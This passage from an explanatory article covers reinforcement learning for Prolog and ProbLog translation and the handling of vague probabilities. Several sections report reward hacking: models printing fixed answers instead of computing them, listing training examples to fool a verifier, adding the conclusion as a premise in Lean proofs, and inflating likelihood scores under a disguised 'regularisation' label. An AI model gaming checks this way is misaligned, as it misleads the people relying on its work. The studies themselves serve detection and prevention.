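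A low loss can also be misleading. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), which translates written requirements into temporal logic, warns that a model can match its training examples closely and still produce formulas that fail verification. Adding a reward from a verifier increased the share of formulas with the right meaning by more than 30% in relative terms.

### Rewarding what the program returns

Most of the recent experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. For each problem, the model writes a group of programs, and each program's reward is compared with the average for the group:

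advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the model writes four programs for the amylase question and two of them give the right answer. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5.

| Program | ProbLog's answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | 1.13% | 1 | +1 |
| amylase figures swapped between the two groups | 1.75% | 0 | −1 |
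| undefined name | none | 0 | −1 |
| separate rules for the three amylase levels | 1.13% | 1 | +1 |

Training makes every token of the first and fourth programs more likely and every token of the other two less likely. GRPO keeps training stable by limiting how much a single update can gain from changing a token's probability. Many versions also penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point.

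The example shows two weaknesses. The fourth program contains a translation error but happens to give the right answer to this question, so training reinforces the error. The second program gets no credit for its correct lines, because the advantage applies to the whole program.

GRPO also learns nothing from a group in which every program gets the same reward. If the model is right with probability p and writes G programs, the chance of a group with both right and wrong answers is

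1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

A group of four programs has an 88% chance of including both right and wrong ones if the model is right half the time, but only a 4% chance if it is right 1% of the time. Using 32 attempts per problem would raise the 4% to 28%. Lu and colleagues used that many in their experiments without a solver, but their smallest model still learned to guess.

For answer set programming, Schrader and colleagues used training data filtered by a solver, an approach that falls between training on reference programs and training on correct answers. They also tried learning from pairs of accepted and rejected programs, but this worked slightly less well in early tests. One weakness of the filter was that it accepted any translation of a clue that did not rule out the known solution, even one that left out part of the clue.

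### School arithmetic in Prolog

In *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool* (December 2025, since revised), Niklas Mellgren, Peter Schneider-Kamp and Lukas Galke Poech compared supervised training with reinforcement learning, for which they used GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5 3B, a small model from 2024, on 1,750 GSM8K problems, using a corrected version of the Prolog programs from the 2024 study.

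The basic reward gives 2 points for the right answer, 1 for a wrong number, and half a point if the program runs without returning a number. The model can get up to 2.5 more points for using typical Prolog constructions and keeping to the required format, in which it first reasons in English and then writes the program.

The table shows the results on 375 other problems. A program counts as structurally valid if it has at least one arithmetic constraint and at least one fact or rule besides the final one that returns the answer.

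| How the model answers | Supervised: correct (%) | Reinforcement: correct (%) | Supervised: valid structure (%) | Reinforcement: valid structure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one try | 21.6 | 85.3 | 64.3 | 1.1 |
| resampling, up to 20 tries | 65.1 | 89.9 | 66.1 | 1.6 |
| error feedback in one conversation | 79.2 | 84.3 | 49.6 | 5.1 |
| error feedback with fresh starts | 55.5 | 86.1 | 52.5 | 5.9 |

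The model trained with reinforcement learning is far ahead when each model gets one try, but its lead shrinks to five points when both get error feedback in one conversation. With 375 problems, each of the two scores with feedback has a standard error of about two points, so the five-point lead could be due to chance.

The large gap with one try may be due more to the settings than to the two methods. To keep the comparison controlled, the Danish researchers gave supervised fine-tuning the same settings as reinforcement learning, with one pass through the data and a learning rate of 0.000005. The learning rate determines how much each update changes the weights. Schrader and colleagues used ten times that rate and up to ten passes for their answer set programs, and the QUITE training made twelve passes. The Danish researchers looked for better settings for reinforcement learning and found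 none, but they report no such search for the supervised baseline. Results from the 2024 study also suggest that the baseline was undertrained. The supervised models in that study got 41% to 70% of GSM8K problems right with one program each, although they were larger and had about four times as much training data.

The reinforcement scores are also somewhat inflated, because they come from the same problems the researchers used to compare prompts and rewards. On the official GSM8K test, the same model scored 74.0% with one try and 78.2% with resampling. Training on all 7,473 problems raised these scores by only one or two points. According to the paper, Qwen2.5 7B, a larger model from the same family, scored 91.6% without this training.

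Pennino and colleagues, who trained models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on the same kind of problem, found that reinforcement learning can also make a model worse. With one example in the prompt, their 7-billion-parameter model solved 81.4% of the problems in at least one of four attempts before training and 67.2% afterwards. Its reasoning had become shorter and its programs repetitive. Training penalized the model for moving away from its original version, and the researchers attributed the decline to this penalty, which they thought kept the model from learning a very different style of programming. When they removed the penalty and added a reward for reasoning of about 90 to 130 tokens, the score rose to 89.3%.

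Their reward also subtracts a full point for a wrong answer but only half a point for a syntax error, whereas the basic reward in the Danish study is higher for a wrong number than for a program that returns no number. The first scheme is safer for a user who can't check the answer, because an invalid program at least shows that something went wrong.

### Programs that only print the answer

The structure figures in the table reveal what the most accurate model had learned. In one problem, Louise needs 60 cakes and has already baked half of them. Today she bakes half of the remaining cakes, and tomorrow a third of what is left after that. The model worked through these steps in English, got 10, and wrote this program (leaving out a line that loads a library):

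```
solve(C) :- C = 10.
```

Prolog has nothing to calculate here. A program that did the reasoning could look like this:

```
cakes_needed(60).

solve(Left) :-
    cakes_needed(N),
    { A = N - N/2 },
    { B = A - A/2 },
    { Left = B - B/3 }.
```

A reader can compare each line of the second program with the problem, but the first program shows only the result, so the reader has to rely on the English reasoning to learn where it came from. The researchers point to growing evidence that such reasoning does not always show how a model reached its answer.

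The reinforcement learning model's 64-point lead over the supervised model with one try is weak evidence that reinforcement learning teaches a model to write better Prolog, because the reinforcement learning model was mostly solving the problems in English. About two thirds of the supervised model's programs had a valid structure, so it was mostly trying to translate the problems into Prolog.

Mellgren and colleagues call this behaviour reward hacking, which means getting a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. They wanted the model to reason in Prolog and reach the right answer, but the basic reward depends only on the answer and the form of the response. The model can get the same reward by reasoning in English and printing the result, which is easier because it was trained on far more English than Prolog.

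The term fits some of their results better than others, because some of the instructions encouraged the shortcut. The simplest of their four prompts contains a template whose only calculation line sets X to the "final numeric answer", and the error feedback includes a similar line. A model that fills in such a template is following instructions. The prompt used for the scores above suggests the shortcut less strongly, since the model is told to write executable code that computes the answer but can choose whether to define intermediate values.

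The measure of structure is also crude. For another problem, about the number of bunnies among 36 pets, the model wrote:

```
solve(X) :- {X = 36 - (0.25 * 36 + 0.50 * 36)}.
```

This counts as structurally invalid because it has no separate fact or rule, but a reader can easily check it. The 1.6% figure therefore doesn't mean that the other 98.4% of programs contained no reasoning. Conversely, a program could pass by stating an irrelevant fact and then setting the answer to 10 inside a constraint.

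### The price of rewarding structure

The researchers also tried a reward that includes points for structure. A program earns these points for each extra fact or rule and each constraint, up to a limit, but loses 80% of them if it sets the answer to a fixed number. It also earns points for resembling the reference program. Correctness counts for 15% of the total early in training and 45% at the end.

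The table compares this richer reward with the basic one for three prompts. In the first, the model is asked for structured code. In the second, it is also asked to review its reasoning. The third requires a separate fact for every number in the problem. All figures are percentages, and "resampling" again means up to 20 tries.

| Prompt | Reward | Correct, one try | Correct, resampling | Valid structure, one try | Valid structure, resampling |
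|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| structured code | basic | 85.3 | 89.9 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| structured code | richer | 64.3 | 83.7 | 66.9 | 89.6 |
| with review | basic | 74.4 | 88.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| with review | richer | 72.0 | 87.7 | 76.3 | 91.5 |
| a fact for every number | basic | 34.4 | 66.9 | 49.6 | 94.7 |
| a fact for every number | richer | 26.3 | 62.4 | 42.4 | 90.4 |

With the first prompt, the richer reward got the model to write real programs again, but accuracy was 21 points lower with one try and 6 points lower with resampling. Mellgren and colleagues conclude that accuracy trades off against auditability, meaning how well people can check the reasoning. They suggest that extra requirements create more opportunities for mistakes and make the reward harder to optimise. With the third prompt, for example, many programs failed because they left a variable without a value.

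With the second prompt, however, the richer reward raised the share of structurally valid programs from 1% to 91% with resampling, while accuracy fell by less than one point, well within the margin of error for 375 problems. The trade-off seems to depend on the prompt, so it may be avoidable. With the third prompt, the model produced structured programs even under the basic reward, which shows that instructions can help elicit them.

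These results weaken one of the main arguments for using a solver, because a program that only prints a number contains no reasoning to inspect. A developer who wants inspectable reasoning has to measure how often the programs contain it, because accuracy alone doesn't show whether they do.

Pennino and colleagues also found programs with fixed values instead of general rules, especially from smaller models. They don't report how often this happened. Since accuracy improved as the English reasoning got longer, part of their gain may have come from solving the problems in English.

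### Shortcuts in other formal languages

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse et al., 2026) found similar behaviour in tasks where a model has to discover a rule. Models were given descriptions of trains and asked for a rule that explains which of them go east, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". Some models from the GPT-5 family, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, listed the eastbound trains by name instead. A verifier that only checks the given trains accepts such a list. GPT-5 mini did this 0, 32 and 84 times at low, medium and high reasoning effort, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 never did.

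To catch the shortcut, the researchers renamed all the trains and cars and ran the model's rule again, since a real rule would still work but a list of the old names would not. They also trained two identical models with different checks. The one trained with the ordinary verifier increasingly relied on shortcuts, while the one trained with the renaming test hardly used them. This is good evidence that an incomplete check during training can cause shortcuts and that a better check can prevent them.

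Models don't always take a shortcut when one is available. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) had GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translate 303 logic problems into the language of the proof checker Lean and prove the conclusions. A model could cheat by adding the conclusion to the premises. When the models wrote the translation and proof together, the researchers found no systematic cheating, even when they told the models which answer to prove, and the models often reported failure instead.

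The results differed when the models had to settle on a translation first and write the proof in a second step. GPT-5 added assumptions in 107 of 909 attempts, and in 59 of these the added assumption was the conclusion itself. It tended to do this after a failed proof. DeepSeek-R1 rarely changed the translation in the second step, but it sometimes mistranslated premises in the first, and another language model serving as a judge did not notice the errors. The study did not train the models, so it shows how already trained models behave, not how training with a particular reward would change them.

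The closest evidence for probabilistic programs comes from *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis* (Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues, 2026), which used GRPO to train Qwen3 4B to write PyMC programs that explain the results of three coin flips. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the program gave to the observed results. A probability can't exceed one, so a valid program can't score above zero. Some programs scored as high as 20 by using a PyMC command that adds an arbitrary amount to the score, sometimes under a harmless-sounding name such as "regularisation".

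The first faulty programs appeared within five training steps in both runs. They were still uncommon when the runs ended after fewer than 30 steps, and only 106 of about 34,600 valid programs scored above zero. Karwowski and colleagues then designed a restricted language without such commands and proved that its programs can't inflate their scores in this way. Plain ProbLog has similar protection, since the probabilities of its possible worlds always add up to one. But someone training a model to translate texts into ProbLog would normally reward right answers, and that reward has the same weakness seen in the Prolog experiments, because a program can just state the answer.

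### From Prolog to ProbLog

No published experiment seems to train a model on ProbLog's answers, and Mellgren and colleagues list probabilistic programming among the areas they have not explored. The basic method would be the same. ProbLog returns an exact answer within milliseconds, so running thousands of programs during training would take little compute. Researchers already do something similar with optimisation problems, where a model turns a description of costs and limits into a program for a solver. *Solver-Informed RL* (2025) is an early example. *Learning to Model Optimization Problems from Solver Outcomes* (2026) uses GRPO and rewards a program if the solver's result matches the known answer within a tolerance. *PEARL* (2026) trains a model to revise its program over several rounds of solver output.

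The tolerance would matter a great deal for ProbLog. On the amylase question, a reward with BLInD's tolerance of 0.01 would accept the correct 1.13%, but also 1.75% from the program with swapped figures and 1.87% from the one with a missing rule. QUITE's stricter limit would reject both faulty programs, but would accept the one with separate rules for the amylase levels.

How strongly training would favor solving the problem in English depends on the model. Even a model with 3 billion parameters can usually do school arithmetic, which takes a few short steps. A network with 27 premises is much harder to calculate without ProbLog, so a small model might have to use ProbLog to get any reward. A model that can do long calculations reliably could still solve the problem in English. The Prolog results may therefore be a better guide to what would happen with today's strongest models than with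 small ones.

Long programs cause a different problem. If a model translates each premise correctly 80% of the time, and mistakes are independent, it gets all 27 right only once in about 400 attempts. Almost every group would then contain only failures, and GRPO would learn very little. At 98% per premise, more than half of the programs would be correct. This is a reason to start with supervised fine-tuning and then continue with reinforcement learning, as *SAT-RL* (Sun and Meel, 2026) does for logic puzzles. It first fine-tunes a model on 1,260 example solutions that call a solver, partly to reduce the number of invalid programs when reinforcement learning begins.

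Their reward also checks more than the answer. A model gets one point for the right answer and another if its formula is logically equivalent to the true one. A solver tests equivalence by looking for a case in which one formula is true and the other false. A wrong answer loses slightly more than one point and "I don't know" loses none, so guessing on a yes-or-no question lowers the score on average. Sun and Meel report substantial improvements, both on puzzles like those in training and on other kinds.

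A similar check would be possible for ProbLog. BLInD and QUITE were built from complete probability tables, so training could involve running many queries about the same network on each generated program and comparing all the answers with the correct ones. If the queries included some that rule out a value, such as the one about an amylase level that is not normal, the check would also catch the program with separate rules. The reward could give partial credit for each premise that a program reproduces correctly, which would help with long texts.

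Translating the premises before the question, as in QUITE, would also make the shortcut harder, because there is no answer to print at that stage. The system would still have to reject any new facts or rules when the question is translated, because GPT-5 added assumptions at that step in the Lean experiment.

Reinforcement learning does not need reference programs, but this is less of an advantage with ProbLog than with Prolog, because the programs were the easy part of making QUITE. Varied and accurate English text is harder to get, and both reinforcement learning and training on reference programs need it.

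## Text that does not state every probability

The main experiments with ProbLog use texts that state every probability and make clear which variables depend on which. Most real texts do neither. A medical report might call gallstones "unlikely", or say how common flatulence is among patients with gallstones but not among those without. Schrader and colleagues list this as a limitation of their work and mention production plants, where people often know only part of the probability distribution and may be unaware of some of the factors.

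### What ProbLog needs when the text leaves a gap

ProbLog can learn missing probabilities from records of past cases, but with only a text to go on, someone has to choose a number for every statement. Suppose the gallstones text lacks premise 3, so the probability x of flatulence in patients without gallstones is unknown. The answer to the amylase question is then

(0.001124 + 0.008554x) / (0.060092 + 0.8469x)

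This falls from 1.87% to 1.07% as x goes from 0 to 1. The incomplete text narrows the answer to a range less than one percentage point wide, but ProbLog returns a single number. Omitting the statement sets x to zero under the closed-world assumption.

A vague word causes the same problem. If the text says that flatulence is "unlikely" without gallstones, the program needs a number, such as 20%:

```
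0.20::flatulence :- \+ gallstones.
```

ProbLog then returns 1.24%. The calculation is exact, but the 20% is a guess about what the writer meant.

A missing dependence is easier to overlook. Suppose we know from the text only that 42.5% of patients have flatulence and 1.14% have a very high amylase level. The obvious program states these as two separate facts, which ProbLog treats as independent, so observing flatulence leaves the probability of a very high amylase level at 1.14%. Given the two figures, the true probability could be anywhere from 0% to 2.7%, depending on how often the two conditions occur together.

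### QUITE with words instead of numbers

QUITE contains a second version of every premise, with expressions such as "unlikely" in place of the numbers. Researchers call these words of estimative probability, a term that goes back to a 1964 article by Sherman Kent. To choose the words, Schrader and colleagues used a survey by Wade Fagen-Ulmschneider, who asked more than 100 people what probability they associate with each expression:

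| Expression | Probability |
|---|---|
| certain | 100% |
| almost certain | 95% |
| highly likely | 90% |
| very good chance | 80% |
| likely, probably, probable | 70% |
| better than even | 60% |
| about even | 50% |
| probably not | 25% |
| unlikely | 20% |
| little chance, chances are slight, improbable | 10% |
| highly unlikely | 5% |
| almost no chance | 2% |
| impossible | 0% |

The researchers replaced each probability in a premise with the closest expression in the table, except that values just below 45% became "probably not" instead of "about even". In 10% of cases they used the second-closest expression, to imitate differences between speakers.

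Without these random changes, the gallstones text would use "almost no chance" for a very high amylase level both with and without gallstones, because 1.87% and 1.01% are both closest to 2%, the table's value for that phrase. Someone who translated the words back with the same table would get an answer of about 2%, whatever the patient's symptoms.

The probabilities also no longer add up to 100%. For patients with gallstones, the three amylase levels become "almost certain" (95%), "highly unlikely" (5%) and "almost no chance" (2%). An annotated disjunction can't total 102%, so the program would have to rescale them. For flatulence, the total is only 85%, because its presence becomes "probably not" (25%) and its absence "better than even" (60%). The program could use either 25% or 40% for its presence, but either number would contradict one of the two phrases.

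### Results with words

The table shows the main results for this version. As before, the typical error counts a missing answer as 50%.

| Model | Method | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | No valid answer (%) | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | question only | 5.7 | 82.1 | 12.2 | 0.391 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | chain of thought (CausalCoT) | 8.7 | 89.1 | 2.2 | 0.341 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | prompted for ProbLog | 0.4 | 8.7 | 90.8 | 0.362 |
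| Mistral 7B | fine-tuned to write the number | 3.6 | 96.4 | 0.0 | 0.344 |
| Mistral 7B | fine-tuned on ProbLog | 1.3 | 32.8 | 65.9 | 0.319 |
| none | always answer 50% | 0.9 | 99.1 | 0.0 | 0.363 |

The percentage of correct answers means little here because Schrader and colleagues still calculated the reference answers from the original numbers and allowed an error of only one part in ten thousand. A model that read the gallstones text perfectly would answer 2% instead of 1.13% and be marked wrong. A model can recover the exact answer only by luck or in special cases, such as when "impossible" or "certain" determines the answer. The researchers therefore focus on the typical error.

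By that measure the fine-tuned ProbLog model did best, although about two thirds of its programs were invalid. For all of those, the score uses the constant 50%. The two parts can be separated because squared errors add up. The typical error was 0.299 for the 34.1% of programs that ran, so the error e for the others follows from

0.319² = 0.341 × 0.299² + 0.659 × e²

This gives e ≈ 0.33. Always answering 50% has a typical error of 0.363 over all questions, so its error on the questions whose programs ran would be about 0.42. The programs' error on those questions was 0.30. These figures are approximate because the published scores seem to be averages over several training runs. The programs that ran were therefore much better than always answering 50%, but they covered only a third of the questions.

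The comparison with GPT-4 is less informative. GPT-4 answered 98% of the questions itself, and its large errors counted in full, while most of the fine-tuned model's failures were scored as an answer of 50%. A fair test would compare the two on the same questions, or use GPT-4's answer whenever a program is invalid. Schrader and colleagues describe the two as performing on par, which is reasonable given a gap of 0.022 on ten networks. They conclude that this version needs more training data because so many programs were invalid. Probabilities that add up to more than 100%, as in the amylase example, may also cause invalid programs.

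### What the words mean to people and models

A fixed table does not account for context. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people use "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%. They also take the same expression to mean a higher probability when the event is common than when it is rare, so "unlikely" may mean a higher probability for flatulence than for a rare disease. When events are equally common, people take the expression to mean a higher probability if the consequences are severe.

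Recent language models assign these words probabilities similar to those people assign. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to give probabilities for eleven expressions. The models' averages were in the same order as human averages from 20 earlier studies and mostly close to them. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged 51% for the models and 37% for people. Most models also gave higher numbers than people for "unlikely" and "improbable".

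Neither people nor the models were fully consistent. Their numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" should add up to 100%, but the totals were 85% for people and about 96% for the models. When Petridis and colleagues also asked for an explanation, each model's answers varied less, but the models disagreed more with one another. The probabilities in a program may therefore depend on which model translated the text.

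The words that models write are harder to interpret. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected the values that people assign to 115 expressions and used them to interpret how models described their confidence in their own answers. This often helped indicate whether an answer was right, but for GPT-4o on school arithmetic it was worse than chance. They got better results by estimating each expression's value from how often the model's answers were right when it used that expression. A text by a language model may therefore need a different table of values from a text by a doctor.

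### Asking a language model for missing numbers

If the text doesn't indicate a probability, a language model can estimate it from general knowledge. Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025) tested this on 80 published networks in *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*. They gave the models the arrows and a description of each variable, and asked them to fill in the probability tables. For most models, asking about each value separately and then rescaling the answers to add up to one worked best.

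All the models without a reasoning mode, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did better than a table of equal probabilities. That is a weak baseline. If premise 5 were missing from the gallstones text, for example, equal probabilities for the three amylase levels would raise the answer from 1.13% to 28.9%. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did worse than comparable models without a reasoning mode.

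The estimates are more useful in combination with a little data. The researchers treat an estimate q as if it came from α imaginary cases, and combine it with n real cases, of which c had the value in question:

p = (αq + c) / (α + n)

Suppose a model estimates that 2% of patients without gallstones have a very high amylase level, and α is 10, so the estimate counts as much as 10 real patients. If one of 100 real patients has such a level, the combined estimate is (0.2 + 1) / 110, or 1.09%. Three real cases combined with GPT-4o's estimates gave better tables than 30 real cases alone. With 10,000 cases, the data alone did best.

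These networks are public, so the models may have seen some of the tables in training. Nafar and colleagues warn that being more accurate than assigning equal probabilities does not make the estimates good enough for healthcare, where they should serve only as starting points.

### Writing the whole model from background knowledge

A text may also leave out variables that matter. In *From Word Models to World Models*, Wong, Grand and colleagues (2023) proposed that a language model should translate sentences into a probabilistic program and leave the reasoning to general inference methods. They also suggested that the language model could write the background model, including concepts that the program doesn't yet contain. They illustrate the proposal with small examples about tug-of-war matches, family trees and objects on a table.

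*Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* turns that proposal into a series of steps. The language model first translates the observations and the question, using names it has not yet defined. It then describes the relevant background, for instance that stronger athletes tend to row faster, and lists which variables depend on which. Finally, it writes a program that defines all the names. QUITE uses the opposite order, which makes sense when the premises already contain all the variables. In the stepwise method, the question has to come first because it determines which background knowledge is relevant.

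The researchers tested the system on stories about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. In the hardest of three experiments, the stories included new details that other participants had made up. The system's answers matched human judgements better than those of the same language model without a program, with or without a chain of thought. Human judgements are a suitable test for a theory of how people think, but they don't show whether the probabilities are accurate.

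A single program also commits the user to one set of assumptions. Domke (2025), in *Large Language Bayes*, instead has a language model write many programs for the same problem and gives each a weight proportional to the probability it assigned to the observed data:

weight of program m = P(data | m) / Σ P(data | m′), over all programs m′

In one test, a user has recorded the weather for 22 days, the last three of them rainy, and wants to know whether it will rain tomorrow. It rained on 8 of the 22 days, and on 17 of the 21 later days the weather was the same as the day before. (Domke gives 14 of 21, which doesn't match the printed data.) Two simple programs show how the weights work:

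| Assumption | Probability of the data | Weight | Chance of rain tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| every day has an 8/22 chance of rain | 0.00000055 | 3% | 36% |
| the weather stays the same with probability 17/21 | 0.000018 | 97% | 81% |

The weighted average is about 80%, while a plain average would be 59%. Domke's 1,024 programs, which Llama 3.3 70B wrote in the statistical language Stan, gave similar averages of 79% with weights and 57% without.

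The weights clearly helped in one other test, finding the density of gold along a rod from 150 measurements. For opinion polls and city temperatures, they had no obvious advantage over a plain average. Many programs again failed to run. About 94% of the rain programs ran, but only 55% of the poll programs and about 1% of the gold programs did. In several tests, one program got almost all the weight, so the final answer rested on a single set of assumptions. The method also needs data, and the gallstones text describes one patient with one observation, which is too little to tell good programs from bad ones.

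### Dividing the estimates and the logic differently

In *OrLog*, the search system described earlier, the language model estimates only whether simple statements are true. For the query "Museums in Paris or Amsterdam but not art museums", it considers each candidate and judges whether it is a museum, whether it is in Paris, and so on. The score for each statement comes from the numbers that the model assigns to "True" and "False" as the next word:

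score = exp(t) / (exp(t) + exp(f))

ProbLog then combines the scores. With invented scores for one candidate, the program might be:

```
0.95::museum.
0.90::paris.
0.05::amsterdam.
0.20::art.

match :- museum, paris, \+ art.
match :- museum, amsterdam, \+ art.
query(match).
```

ProbLog returns 0.688. It treats the two cities as independent, so it allows for a museum in both at once. An annotated disjunction for the cities would give 0.722. The logic is exact in both programs, but the format introduced the assumption of independence.

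The researchers tested the system on 1,727 queries about Wikipedia articles. The table shows how often the top result was correct with Llama 3.3 70B and the better of two search engines.

| Method | Name only (%) | Name and article text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| search engine alone | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| language model judges the whole query | 19.2 | 26.3 |
| language model scores statements, ProbLog combines them | 16.1 | 30.8 |

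With the article text, ProbLog improved the results, especially for queries with "or", which the language model often read as "and". Without the text, ProbLog made the results worse than the search engine's original order, and the researchers attribute this to unreliable scores. Nafar and colleagues had a similar problem when they took probabilities from the model's next-word predictions. The resulting tables were worse than random ones.

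*BayesAgent* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) has the language model do the inference as well. In this question-answering method, the model names a few hidden variables, such as whether a search result is relevant to the question. It describes in words how they depend on one another, then estimates their probabilities in its response. A short calculation combines several responses with the same kind of formula that Nafar and colleagues use for imaginary and real cases.

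The main benefit was better calibration. On a set of science questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 1.05 percentage points, compared with 8.65 for the strongest alternative in the main test. Accuracy rose only from 85.2% to 86.4%. In another test, Huang and colleagues gave the model explanations that belonged to different questions. The model detected 87% of these mismatches but also wrongly flagged 22% of the matching explanations. Since no solver does the inference, nothing guarantees that the final probability follows from the earlier estimates.

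### Exact calculation with guessed numbers

A guess can look like knowledge in ProbLog's output. An answer of 0.0113 looks the same whether a probability in the program came from a study of thousands of patients or from a language model's guess at what "unlikely" means. Only the calculation is guaranteed to be correct, so an answer based on a guess is no better supported than the guess.

A language model that answers such a question directly has to make the same guesses, but without writing them down. In a program, each guess has its own line, so a user can change it and run the program again. The table shows what happens to the amylase question when one of two premises contains a word instead of a number and all the other numbers stay the same.

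| Expression | Number | Answer if it describes flatulence without gallstones | Answer if it describes very high amylase without gallstones |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | 2% | 1.68% | 1.98% |
| highly unlikely | 5% | 1.51% | 4.56% |
| little chance | 10% | 1.37% | 8.85% |
| unlikely | 20% | 1.24% | 17.4% |
| about even | 50% | 1.12% | 43.2% |
| likely | 70% | 1.09% | 60.4% |

The guess about flatulence barely changes the answer, which stays between 1.1% and 1.2% for anything from "unlikely" to "likely". The guess about amylase nearly determines it. A doctor could easily use "highly unlikely" and "little chance" for the same risk, yet one gives 4.6% and the other 8.9%. The amylase figure is therefore the most useful one to look up, which would not be clear from a language model's direct answer.

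Changing one number at a time works less well when there are many guesses. Even with only a high and a low value for each premise, a network with 34 uncertain premises has about 17 billion combinations. A computer can instead draw every number at random from a plausible range, run the program a few thousand times and report how much the answers vary. This still understates the uncertainty if the guesses tend to be wrong in the same direction, for example because a model assigns too high a probability every time the text says "unlikely".

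Changing the numbers in a program can't reveal a missing variable. The gallstones program leaves out pancreatitis, an inflammation that can raise amylase sharply, so it can't be used to calculate how much the answer would change for a patient with symptoms of it. Comparing programs with different variables, as Domke does, can reveal the omission if at least one of them includes the disease. Without data to choose between the programs, a user would do better to report the range of the programs' answers than a single figure.
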